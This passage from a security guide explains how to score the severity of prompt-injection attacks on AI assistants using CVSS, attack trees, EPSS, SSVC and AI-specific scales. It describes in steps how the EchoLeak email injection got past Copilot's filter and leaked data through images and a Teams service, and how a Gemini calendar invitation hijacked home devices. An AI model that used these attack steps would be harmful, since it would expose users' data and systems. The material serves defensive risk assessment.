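*AV* (attack vector) is how close the attacker has to be, *AC* (attack complexity) is how much success depends on special conditions, *PR* is the level of privileges the attacker needs, and *UI* is whether a legitimate user has to do something. Easier attacks get higher values. A simple attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from a user has values of 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which gives the maximum *E* of 3.89. If the attack is complex, *AC* drops to 0.44 and *E* to 2.22. The researchers took most of the values from published CVEs that resembled each step.

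They combined the steps using three rules:

- If any one of several steps is enough (OR), use the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
- If the attacker needs all the steps in any order (AND), use the lowest score, because the hardest step sets the difficulty.
- If the steps have to happen in order, also use the lowest score.

They assigned impact only to the attacker's goal. Many attack paths share steps, such as a stolen login, so assigning impact to each step would count the same harm several times.

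In the small worked example, an attacker can get in by either of two routes, which score 2.8 and 1.6. Only one is needed, so this stage takes the higher score, 2.8. The injection that follows scores 2.1. The attacker needs both stages, so the path takes the lower score, 2.1. The attacker's goal is to leak health records, which has a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. Under CVSS, this has a value of 0.56, and multiplying by 6.42 gives an impact score of 3.6. Adding the path and impact scores gives 2.1 + 3.6 = 5.7, which is in the medium band.

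The score of 2.1 also depends on a doubtful rule for rating the injection's complexity. The injection gets the rating shared by most of the ways in, and a tie counts as high complexity. Here one way in is simple and the other is complex, so the injection counts as complex. The researchers call this way of breaking ties conservative, but it lowers the score. Without the harder way in, the injection would score about 3.7 and the path 2.8, for a final score of 6.4. Finding a second, harder way in therefore wrongly makes the system look safer.

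More generally, the minimum rule can overstate the likelihood of an attack that needs several steps. If an attack needs five independent steps in a row and each works half the time, all five succeed in 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of attempts, but the rule gives the whole chain the same score as one step. The maximum rule can understate the likelihood of success when an attacker has several alternatives. If five independent alternatives each work half the time, at least one works about 97% of the time, but the score is again that of a single step.

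Exploitability is not a probability, so this is only an analogy, although Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to estimate likelihood. The minimum rule also has some merit, because steps are often not independent and attackers can try again. An attacker who sends a 3% attack 100 times, with a fresh chance each time, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The minimum is a reasonable upper limit on how easy a path is. It is much less useful for deciding whether to add another barrier, because a second barrier as strong as the first leaves the score unchanged.

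The final scores barely distinguished the paths, as 13 of the 15 main branches in the three trees scored 7.5. The researchers explain that they chose serious goals and attacks that an outsider could carry out over a network with no defences in place, and that CVSS has only a few values for each factor. They recommend using the scores mainly to compare defences, and the trees to find weak points.

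Some weaknesses recur across the trees. Weak authentication is one of the preconditions for hijacking a session, manipulating the orchestrator and leaking session data, and it is also in the group of preconditions shared by all seven ways of blocking access. This makes it an important choke point, but fixing it alone would not lower the scores for blocking access, because the same group includes input interfaces with no limit on traffic. These also score 3.89, and under the OR rule the attacker would use them instead. For prompt injection, the highest-scoring way in was malware on a user's computer, at 3.89, while a stolen login and a malicious employee each scored 2.84.

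Nagaraja and Bahsi then compared four portfolios (sets of defences) against the prompt injection path. They rated costs, including engineering, infrastructure, operations and inconvenience to users, from 1 to 4.

| Defences | Getting in | Injecting the prompt | Whole path | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
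| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guard the prompt only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting users' computers helps least, because attackers can still use a stolen login. Guarding the prompt is more effective and can cost less. Human approval is the most expensive measure and does not lower the path score, because getting in is already as hard as getting past the approval. The researchers still see a use for it as a final safeguard on high-impact clinical actions. For attacks on the orchestrator, restricting what it may run reduced the path score to 1.62 on its own, the same as hardening every entry point.

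The researchers assumed these improvements by deciding which CVSS value each defence would change and recalculating the score, without attacking a defended system. One of the prompt guards uses delimiters to separate instructions from data. Ye and colleagues found in an experiment that role tags had little effect on how a model classified text, which is a reason to doubt how much the delimiters help.

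The order of the portfolios also depends on the attacker needing a foothold. Anyone can write to the invented company's support address, so getting in scores 3.89 however well the company protects its logins. Hardening the other ways in would not change the path score. Guarding the prompt would still reduce it to 2.22, and adding human approval would reduce it to 1.62. Human approval is the most expensive measure and made no difference to the score in the healthcare study, but it would be worth considering here.

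### EchoLeak: a serious path made of minor links

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. It let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs built the attack path. Most of the account describes how they bypassed a series of safeguards.

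Only employees could use Copilot, but it read their email, and anyone could email them. Microsoft had a filter for prompt injections, but the researchers got past it by writing their email as if the instructions were for the employee and never mentioning AI. Copilot would read the email only if it seemed relevant to an employee's question, so the researchers made it long and covered many workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave. A question about any of these topics could bring the email into the model's input.

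The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive information available in a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in one less common format. If the employee clicked such a link, the information would leak. To remove the need for a click, the researchers used an image, which a browser requests automatically. However, the browser would load images only from approved domains, which did not include the attacker's server.

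The last step used a Microsoft Teams service that was on an approved domain and would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to this service, which passed the data on to the attacker. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it required the employee to accept an invitation. The Teams route only required the employee to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

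Most of these faults would look minor in a list of bugs. A filter misses a politely worded email, a link remover overlooks an unusual format, and a preview service fetches the address it receives. Assessed separately, each might wait months for a fix. The complete attack path shows their importance much more clearly. It also shows that closing only the Teams route would have been a weak repair, because the SharePoint route would still have worked on anyone who accepted the invitation.

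In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) compare each step with the defence that should have stopped it. They treat the retrieval of the email as a failure in its own right, because it placed an outsider's text in the same context as internal files. They propose, among other remedies, keeping the two apart and restricting what Copilot can retrieve based on its source. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and said that no customers had been affected.

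A path can also become more serious when an attacker replaces just one step. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product. A researcher reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. It also began with an email and made Copilot collect private data from the inbox, but the victim had to click a link to send the data out. An assessor who had lowered the path's severity rating because it needed a click would have had to revise that rating once someone found a way to send the data without one.

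### Rating complete paths: the Gemini study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) traced attack paths through Google's Gemini assistants and then rated the risk of each one. They adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They listed 14 threats and demonstrated most of them on their own accounts.

In one attack, the victim receives a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim later asks Gemini about the week's events, Gemini's calendar agent reads the title. Google had tried to contain such attacks by allowing only a central orchestrator to start other agents, but the calendar agent passes the instructions to the orchestrator in its output. The instructions tell the assistant to wait until the user says something like "thank you" and then have the home agent open the windows.

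The same study includes a similar attack that streams video of the victim through Zoom. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides this attack into stages. The invitation gives the attacker initial access, a false role leads the model to go beyond its task, and the video stream is the final objective. The attack needs no reconnaissance stage to explore the system first.

Nassi and colleagues rate a threat's financial, operational, safety and privacy harm, and take the highest of the four ratings as its impact. For example, a loss of over $10,000 counts as critical, and so does stealing emails. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and an everyday action by the user (2).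 These scores average 2.5, which counts as "very likely". A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

| Threats | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
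| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 threats, or 71%, were high or above before mitigation, although the paper gives the figure as 73%.

Averaging is a questionable way to combine requirements that an attacker must all meet. An attack that required knowledge of the assistant's internal implementation would score 0 for knowledge, but if it scored 3 on everything else, it would still average 2.5 and count as "very likely". The minimum rule in the healthcare study at least avoids this mistake.

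The ratings after mitigation, in the table's last column, are estimates that assume the defences the researchers proposed. These include isolating agents from one another, checking inputs and outputs, and asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data. The ratings do not apply to the assistants after Google's own fixes, which only partly overlapped with the proposed defences. Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injections, and reported that it had tested these measures internally.

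The researchers assumed that getting past their defences would take a cluster of specialised processors (scored 1), expert skills (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). Timing stays at 3 and user interaction at 2, so the average falls to 1.17, below the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". If one specialised processor were enough, the equipment score would rise from 1 to 2 and the average to 1.33, which is "moderately likely". All six threats rated medium after mitigation would then be rated high.

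## Scoring severity with CVSS and other general systems

Companies usually have more security flaws than their engineers can fix at once, so they need a way to rank them. Most start with CVSS, the severity scale whose formulas are used in the healthcare study's attack-defence trees. A company can adjust a CVSS score for its own circumstances.

### What goes into a CVSS score

CVSS groups its questions, called metrics, by what they describe. Base metrics cover properties of the flaw that stay the same over time, such as whether an attacker needs an account. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the version 4.0 specification, the assessor rates these for the reasonable worst case across everywhere the product might run. Threat metrics, called temporal metrics in version 3.1, cover things that change, such as whether attack code is in circulation. Environmental metrics let an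 organisation adjust the score to its own situation, for example by marking some data as especially sensitive or changing a base value to reflect a protection it has added.

Vendors normally supply the base metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that users add the other two groups, but this requires staff, an up-to-date list of their systems and information about current attacks. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, Mayuresh Dani of the security firm Qualys predicts that organisations without the staff will simply use the vendor's score. NIST also assesses only the base metrics for its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue of CVEs.

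A published score is therefore usually a worst-case figure, calculated without knowledge of the particular customer. The invented company built its assistant itself, so there is no published score and its assessor has to fill in every metric group.

### Scoring the three deployments

Many published records still use CVSS version 3.1, and its formula is simple enough to work through by hand. Four of its eight base metrics measure exploitability: attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. The fifth, scope, is "changed" if a flaw in one component can harm another component that has its own security controls. The last three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high.

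| Metric | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | Low | Low |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | None | None |
| User interaction (UI) | Required: an employee has to act on a false summary | None | None |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged | Changed: the harm reaches the customer records | Changed |
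| Confidentiality (C) | None | High: any of 40,000 records can leak | High |
| Integrity (I) | Low: the summary can be false | Low | High: the attacker can issue refunds and send emails |
| Availability (A) | None | None | None |
| **Score** | **4.3 (medium)** | **9.3 (critical)** | **10.0 (critical)** |

Assessors write these values as a string called a vector, using the abbreviations in the table. The one for Deployment B begins AV:N/AC:L.

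Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out the calculation step by step. It starts by combining the three kinds of loss, where high counts as 0.56, low as 0.22 and none as 0:

*ISS* = 1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)

If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × *ISS*, and the score is the impact plus the exploitability. For Deployment A, that is 1.41 + 2.84 = 4.25, which rounds up to 4.3. If the scope has changed, the impact is

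7.52 × (*ISS* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*ISS* − 0.02)¹⁵

and the formula multiplies the total by 1.08. For Deployment B, *ISS* is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657. The impact is 4.72 and the exploitability 3.89, which gives a score of 9.3. Deployment C has an impact of 5.76 and would score 10.4 if the scale did not stop at 10.

The scores clearly separate A from B and C, but they hardly separate B from C. No metric measures how much money an attacker could take, and the 10.0 maximum removes part of the remaining difference. If the company used the environmental metrics to mark its customer records as highly confidential, B would also score 10.0.

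Environmental metrics are more useful for showing the effect of a change. If the company switches B to a plain-text screen, so that nothing leaves the building, the assessor can replace B's values with A's, and the score drops from 9.3 to 4.3. For a training copy of B that contains only made-up customers, setting the confidentiality loss to none gives a score of 5.8.

The CVSS weights come from expert opinion, not from data on harm. FIRST's experts judged how severe various combinations of values were, and the formula approximates their judgements. NIST (2022) found that it does so closely, with an average discrepancy of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40, but did not test whether the judgements match actual harm.

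### When the injection often fails

The score of 9.3 is based on the assumption that the attack on Deployment B has low complexity. According to the *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator*, low complexity means that an attacker can expect "repeatable success". High complexity means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and takes measurable effort.

Suppose the model ignores the hidden instruction in 49 emails out of 50. An assessor could reasonably rate the attack complexity as high. That change alone lowers B's exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22 and its score from 9.3 to 7.5, which moves B's severity rating from critical to high.

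Another assessor could just as reasonably keep Attack Complexity at Low. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 also tells assessors to assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target's weaknesses, including its default defences, so a filter that the attacker can study in advance is a weak reason for a lower score.

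CVSS has no field for a success rate, so the assessor has to make this judgement and explain it. The choice changes the score by 1.8 points here, more than four times the largest discrepancy that NIST found in the formula. The assessor also has only two values to choose from, so an injection that works 2% of the time and one that works 40% of the time could both get 7.5, or both get 9.3. A report on Deployment B should therefore give the measured success rate next to the score.

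### Separate scores for other systems in version 4.0

CVSS 3.1 handles harm to other systems poorly. Its Scope metric records only whether the harm spreads, and the assessor gives one rating each for confidentiality, integrity and availability, wherever the damage occurs. The vector for Deployment C has a single integrity rating of high, so a reader cannot tell whether an attacker could corrupt the assistant, the payment system or both.

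FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, released in 2023, drops the scope metric. The assessor now rates the three kinds of loss twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems", meaning any others that the attack harms. In Deployment C, the false summary would count as a low integrity loss in the assistant, and the fraudulent refunds as a high integrity loss in the payment system. Separate ratings suit AI-integrated systems well because a redirected model often does most of its damage through other software.

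It also makes the boundary between systems more important. If the company treats the customer database as part of the assistant, a leak counts as an impact on the vulnerable system. If the database has its own administrators and access rules, the leak counts as an impact on a subsequent system. Experienced developers struggle with this too. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor to the XWiki software project's forum could not work out how to rate harm to a visitor's browser, even after reading the user guide. An assessor should write down the boundary before rating anything and use the same one for every flaw in the product.

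The other changes are smaller. User interaction can now be passive or active, which helps distinguish an employee who only opens a page from one who has to click a link. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that must hold in the target before an attack can work. Assessors could also record an unreliable injection here, but the metric has only two values, so it cannot express a success rate either. FIRST also introduced labels that show which groups of metrics a score includes. CVSS-B is a base score alone, and CVSS-BTE adds threat and environmental metrics.

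### Why EchoLeak has two scores

EchoLeak, the flaw that let one email extract internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, received two base scores under CVSS 3.1, both listed in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft gave it 9.3, with the same base vector as Deployment B, and the NVD gave it 7.5.

Microsoft and the NVD agree that an outsider could attack over a network without an account, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. But the NVD rated the scope as unchanged and found no loss of integrity. Changing the scope alone lowers Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2, and also removing the integrity loss lowers it to 7.5.

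Neither organisation explains its choice in the record, but the public description suggests a likely reason. Its single sentence mentions command injection and the disclosure of information over a network. Someone working only from that sentence would see a leak and no sign of altered data or harm to a second system. The change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) fits this explanation, since the NVD added its vector on 10 July 2025 and the record did not link to the researchers' account of the attack until 4 August. The NVD's analyst may still have read about the attack elsewhere, as the press had covered it in June.

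Microsoft's vector matches the published attack better. The email changed what Copilot wrote, which is at least a small loss of integrity, and the data left through the browser and a Teams service. Both scores are based on no user interaction, which is debatable because the employee had to ask Copilot a question. Counting that question would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2.

EchoLeak's score of 7.5 is the same as Deployment B's with high attack complexity, but for different reasons. EchoLeak is a reliable attack whose harm stays within a single system, while the attack on Deployment B is unreliable but its harm spreads to other systems. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it, which lets readers see such differences.

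Microsoft also filled in the temporal metrics, rating attack code as unproven and noting an official fix. These two ratings multiply the base score by 0.91 and 0.95, lowering it from 9.3 to 8.1. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows the same reduction for another Copilot flaw with an identical vector. The 5% reduction for a fix makes sense for software that customers have to update themselves. But Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and customers had nothing to install, so a score of 8.1 greatly overstates their remaining exposure.

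### Do general scales distinguish between attacks on models?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (December 2024) argued in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* that these systems do not suit attacks on language models. They used CVSS and three other systems to score 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and the extraction of training data. Of the other three systems, DREAD averages five ratings out of 10: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact and includes business harms such as lost reputation. SSVC produces a decision about urgency instead of a number.

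Many of the answers barely varied from one attack to the next. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. For SSVC, 53 had a public proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that the attack works. DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9. The researchers concluded that existing systems cannot rank such attacks properly and called for new ones designed for language models. AIVSS is one of several later attempts to create such a system.

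Their method probably made the attacks look more alike than they are. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) scored the attacks, the researchers checked their reasoning, and the final value was an average, which tends to reduce differences. The models also made mistakes; Llama, for example, counted the attacker's own typing as user interaction until the researchers corrected it. When GPT-4o rated two jailbreaks identically, the researchers asked for distinct ratings and it changed several, so some of the remaining variation may be artificial too.

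A metric can still be useful when many flaws get the same answer. About 73% of ordinary software flaws in a much larger dataset also have "network" as their attack vector. The final CVSS scores varied more than the individual answers. The eight prompt injections scored from 5.9 to 9.3.

A more basic objection is that Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored techniques in isolation, not as part of a product. They gave the indirect prompt injection described by Greshake and colleagues a 5.9, with high attack complexity, required user interaction and unchanged scope. EchoLeak used the same general technique, and Microsoft scored it 9.3. The same injection scores from 4.3 to 10.0 across the three deployments of the support assistant. Moia and colleagues likewise link threats to particular uses and design choices, such as where the input comes from and which resources the system can access. When an assessor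 scores the complete attack path, the score reflects differences in access and output.

This reply has limits, since most of the complete paths that Nagaraja and Bahsi scored still received the same value. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's suggestions include adding the attack's success rate and the target's context, both of which would help with Deployment B.

### Scoring from a written description

Assessors often have little more than the short text in a CVE record. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a CVSS vector a language model could infer from that text. The researchers gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and compared the answers with the published CVSS 3.1 values. They removed the CVE numbers to keep the models from recalling known vectors instead of inferring them.

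GPT-5 did best overall, with an average accuracy of 79% across the eight metrics. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always choosing the most common value.

| Metric | Baseline | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 84% | 85% |
| Attack vector | 73% | 88% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% |
| User interaction | 63% | 89% |
| Privileges required | 50% | 72% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 76% |
| Availability | 40% | 68% |
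| Integrity | 37% | 78% |

At 79% accuracy per metric, GPT-5 would get all eight values in a vector right only about 15% of the time if its errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult records, so the true share is likely higher. The result for attack complexity is the most relevant to prompt injection, because that metric lowered Deployment B's score from 9.3 to 7.5. GPT-5 barely beat a fixed guess of "low" on it.

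The researchers blame many of the errors on the descriptions, which they say often omit the privileges an attacker needs, the user's role or the configuration the flaw depends on. Part of their evidence is weak, because they asked GPT-4o to explain a small sample of its own mistakes, and a model's account of its errors may not be accurate. The overlap between models is better evidence. All six were wrong about availability for the same 28.7% of CVEs, and combining their answers raised average accuracy by only one percentage point. Longer descriptions did not help much, so the missing facts matter more than length.

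The published CVSS values are an imperfect benchmark. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Newer models would probably score higher than GPT-5, but they cannot recover facts missing from their input. An assessor who uses a model should give it the data-flow diagram and the attack path as well as the advisory.

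### What EPSS and SSVC add

CVSS measures severity, so a flaw can score 9.3 even if no attacker ever uses it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a CVE in the next 30 days, and updates that estimate daily.

The two Copilot flaws with the same 9.3 vector had very different EPSS scores. EchoLeak's was 7.2% on 16 November 2026, higher than about 94% of all CVEs. CVE-2025-59252's was 0.6% on 1 October 2026, slightly below the median (GCVE, 2025). EchoLeak's greater fame may explain some of the gap. Its score is also hard to interpret because Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, so any attempt to exploit it now should fail.

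EPSS is most useful for the packages inside a product. If the invented company finds two flawed libraries with similar CVSS scores, it can reasonably start with the one that attackers are more likely to target according to EPSS. EPSS cannot help with the assistant's own weakness to injected emails, because that weakness has no CVE number. A low EPSS score is also poor evidence of safety when attackers leave few recognisable traces.

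Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) leads the assessor through a decision tree to one of four outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle (sooner than the normal update schedule) or immediate. Suppliers deciding whether to write a patch and organisations deciding whether to install it both start by asking whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. Suppliers then consider how useful the flaw is to attackers and whether it threatens public safety, while organisations consider how exposed their systems are and what the harm to people and operations would be.

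For the support assistant, several answers are the same in every deployment, because anyone can send an email and an attacker can easily automate it. The deployments differ in the harm that follows, from a misleading summary in A to stolen money and forged company emails in C. SSVC rates that harm directly, and a manager may find "fix this outside the normal schedule" easier to act on than a score of 10.0. The tree still depends on judgement, and because most questions have only two or three possible answers, it can be as coarse as CVSS. Mansour Bahar and Wazan, answering as suppliers, got "immediate" for seven of their eight prompt injections.

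The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes some SSVC answers alongside CVE records, and these answers can change within days. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA rated EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial" on 11 June 2025 and had changed the rating to "total" by 14 June. CISA also answered that there was no known exploitation of the flaw and that attackers could automate it. CISA cannot judge how much the harm would matter to each customer, so customers have to complete the decision tree themselves.

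### The National Vulnerability Database scores fewer flaws

Many companies get their severity scores from the NVD, often through software that reads the database automatically. For years its analysts tried to "enrich" every CVE by adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would enrich only CVEs that meet certain criteria, to concentrate on flaws that could have widespread effects. The others still appear in the database, but are marked "lowest priority", with no date for further work.

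NIST could not keep up with the growth in reported vulnerabilities. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still had a backlog. It moved the backlogged CVEs published before 1 March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. The backlog does not include flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, because NIST has always handled those first.

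It also stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation that submitted a CVE had already provided one. Under this rule, EchoLeak would normally have only Microsoft's 9.3 today. Without the second score, readers would not see that the two scorers disagreed, which was a useful sign that the rating depended on how each interpreted the attack.

The change is likely to affect small AI libraries more than well-known products. A package that connects a model to a database may be essential to one company's assistant but too obscure to meet NIST's criteria. Its users will then depend on the submitter's details, which vary in quality and depth, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). The missing product list can cause more trouble than the missing score, because a tool that matches a company's software against NVD product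 lists may raise no alert for a flawed package.

The invented company can reduce this problem by also checking GitHub's advisories, which list affected packages and versions, and by emailing NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE. NIST handles such requests as its resources allow, so the company should make its own assessment without waiting for a reply.

Even a complete score for a library needs adjusting. Under FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), scorers assume a reasonable worst case for a library because they cannot know how each product will use it. The 9.3 for the flawed port-checking tool suits the company whose model fills in the port number, but the company with a fixed list of ports could give the flaw a far lower environmental score.

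## Scoring severity with scales made for AI

CVSS rates Deployments B and C almost equally, and none of its metrics covers an agent's memory or its freedom to act without approval. Several organisations have written severity scales for AI. Microsoft and the software company Red Hat rate a flaw mainly by what it lets an attacker do to other people. OWASP raises the CVSS score according to how much the agent can do by itself.

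### Rating by outcome

Microsoft publishes the table its security response centre uses as a guide when rating flaws in AI systems. In the November 2024 version, the severity of a prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything.

| What the injection lets an attacker do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
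| The same, but the user has to do something, such as click a link | Important |
| Only influence the model's output | Content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles |

Deployment C is critical on this scale because a stranger's email can make the assistant issue refunds and write to other people without anyone having to act. Deployment B is also critical because the outsider's image loads automatically on the employee's screen. If the company blocked images but left links clickable, B would drop to important. Deployment A gets no security rating because the email can only change a summary.

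The scale takes a minute to apply and needs no arithmetic. However, it puts B and C in the same band, and it would not separate a version of C that could refund £20 from one that could refund £20,000.

The rating also depends heavily on what counts as user interaction. EchoLeak would be critical on this scale if the employee's question to Copilot does not count, as Microsoft assumed in its CVSS score, and important if it does. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit but gives no rule for doing so, which makes an injection that works on one email in 50 as hard to rate on this scale as it is in CVSS.

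The treatment of Deployment A is the most debatable result, and it conflicts with Microsoft's earlier reasoning. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the scale in 2023, put a manipulated response out of scope if only the attacker saw it. It rated severity higher if other users saw the response or if the response fed into decisions that affected them. An employee reads A's false summary and may pay a refund because of it, so A would have qualified under that reasoning.

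The 2024 table no longer uses this test for prompt injection, but it still uses a similar one for poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model or its training data. Poisoning that made A's summaries false would be rated critical, while an email that falsified one summary would be classed as a content issue and get no security rating. Poisoning deserves a higher rating because it can affect every summary, but leaving the email unrated is harder to justify.

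Attacks that extract information through the model have their own rows and are rated by how confidential the information is. For example, copying a confidential model is rated critical, while copying a public one is rated low. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope whatever the prompt contains, so a company that keeps a password or discount code there needs a stricter rule.

Red Hat has a similar scale for the AI models it supplies. Its top two levels, critical and important, closely match Microsoft's. Moderate covers attacks that make the model unavailable or steal other users' data "from the model". Low covers poisoning through malicious fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the attacker chose.

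Data theft therefore appears under both critical and moderate. The scale does not explain why, but Red Hat may mean to separate data a model has memorised from data it can look up. If so, B's leak is critical, because the assistant looks up the records. A's false summary fits none of the four descriptions.

The two companies disagree most about poisoning. Red Hat rates it low, while Microsoft rates it critical if the model's output reaches other users. Red Hat also doesn't change a rating when someone publishes attack code, so its ratings are stable, but assessors have to find out elsewhere whether anyone is using the attack.

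### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

A supplier may not agree that a reported flaw is a vulnerability. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the published rules of 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often that 18% accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

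| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Extracting the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and more than half of the vendors that mention AI flaws are model providers. The pattern is still clear and resembles Microsoft's table. Vendors accept flaws that expose data or bypass permissions but often reject those that only change what the model writes. Google, for instance, excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because a full fix may be impossible.

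The most common reasons for exclusion were a lack of demonstrable impact (eight cases), behaviour that the vendor considers normal for a model (seven) and results that cannot be reproduced consistently (five). Inconsistent results are a poor reason to dismiss a prompt injection. If an attack rarely succeeds, a vendor who tries it ten times may never see it work, but an attacker can keep sending emails until one does. Anyone reporting such a flaw should state the number of attempts and successes, and show the complete path to the data or money.

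Vendors that do accept reports of AI flaws don't generally pay less for them. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used their normal rates, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### How AIVSS adds to a CVSS score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is based on the idea that an agent can make an ordinary flaw worse. OWASP's example is SQL injection, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but much more dangerous in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026).

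Some evidence suggests that CVSS can underrate threats to agents. *SkillVetBench* (2026) covers "skills", packages that give an agent new abilities. Malicious skills that exposed data had an average CVSS 4.0 score of only 1.84, and those that attacked the supply chain averaged 2.30. A language model judge still marked both groups as suspicious, because the danger lay largely in instructions the agent would follow and software it would fetch while running. This comparison shows only that the two methods disagree, because it did not measure harm.

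An AIVSS assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The table shows what earns a full point and how the support assistant might score, assuming weak safeguards and incomplete logs.

| Factor | What earns a full point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without approval | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 0 | 0 | 1 |
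| Language | Ordinary text directly drives tools and plans | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Broad information about its surroundings drives decisions | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | The same input can lead to very different results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory from one session to the next | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions while running | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
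| Multi-agent | Works with other agents in complex ways | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **2.0** | **3.5** | **5.5** |

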